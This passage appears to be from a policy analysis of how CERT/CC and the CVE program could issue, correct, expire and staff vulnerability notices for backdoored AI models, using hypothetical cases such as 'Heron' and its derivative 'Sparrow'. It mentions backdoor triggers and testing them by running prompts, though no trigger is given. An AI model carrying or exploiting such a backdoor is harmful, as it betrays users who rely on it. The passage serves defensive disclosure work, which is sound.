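Mistakes are most likely in the list of derivatives. Suppose the maker of a derivative called Sparrow shows that the hosting site tested an old file, and that the current version is clean. CERT/CC should repeat the test within a few days, change Sparrow's entry, and record the date and reason. It should also send the correction to everyone who privately received the original notice, because some may already have removed Sparrow.

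The machine-readable copy needs the same correction, or tools will keep blocking a clean model after the web page has changed. Deleting the old entry without explanation would be a mistake, because a customer who remembers the warning couldn't tell whether CERT/CC had cleared Sparrow or just lost the page.

If a developer disagrees with the whole finding, CERT/CC can publish the developer's objection beside the evidence, as it did with DeepSeek's in April 2025. If the finding turns out to be false, CERT/CC should withdraw the notice and ask the CVE program to reject the record. It should also announce the mistake publicly, as German law requires BSI to do, and leave a short explanation at the notice's original address.

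The warning should expire after 180 days because by then the developer may have released a clean Heron 2.0 and most users may have moved to it. The warning would still be true of versions 1.0 to 1.2, so CERT/CC should move it from the current warnings to an archive where owners of old copies can find it. If people are still downloading many of the affected derivatives, CERT/CC should renew the warning instead.

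### Does the system have the capacity?

Analysts' time is the main constraint. At the CVE Program's July forum, some participants said incoming reports had risen tenfold or more. They described triage, deciding which reports are real and urgent, as the main bottleneck, and many mentioned burnout. The participants chose to attend a meeting about the problem, so they may be under more strain than most.

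American Banker's *A cyberdefense 'pillar' for banks faces 'existential crisis'* (2026) reported similar warnings from the RSAC security conference, where one panel called the CVE system "weirdly fragile". But Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the July forum that the CVE program exists to name flaws, and that a longer list isn't a catastrophe because only a small fraction of the flaws need urgent action.

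Even 300 model flaws a year, roughly in line with the 2020 estimate by Spring and colleagues, would add only about 0.3% to this year's total of more than 100,000 records. But each case could take far more work. If a case like Heron takes three weeks of an analyst's time and an analyst works 45 weeks a year, one analyst could handle 15 cases a year, and 300 cases would need 20 analysts with machine learning skills.

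CERT/CC probably can't spare them. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the funding to hire enough analysts even for Gold Eagle's software reports, which could wait weeks or months for review. If nobody at CERT/CC opened the Heron report for two months, the researcher might lose patience and publish it herself. Users would then learn about the backdoor from a blog post that might include the trigger but no list of affected derivatives.

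Official priorities could push model flaws further down the queue. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" of vulnerabilities at a conference in August, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. That is sensible when thousands of reports arrive at once. But a backdoor with no known attacks could easily rank below a software flaw that criminals are already using, even if no attacks are known only because nobody has looked.

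NIST made cuts to the NVD in April, so if no federal agency uses Heron, its published record might never get the product names and other details that the NVD used to add. CERT/CC would have to include the hashes, versions and derivatives in the record and keep them up to date.

Automation could take over some of this work. Participants at the July forum said AI already helps them draft CVE records, reproduce flaws and find the right people to contact. Reproducing a backdoor should be easier to automate than reproducing many software flaws, because once somebody has the trigger, they can test it by running prompts and counting results. If the hosting sites paid for testing the derivatives, CERT/CC's analysts could concentrate on judging the evidence, dealing with the developer and writing the notice. If that took one week per case, 300 cases would need about seven analysts instead of 20.
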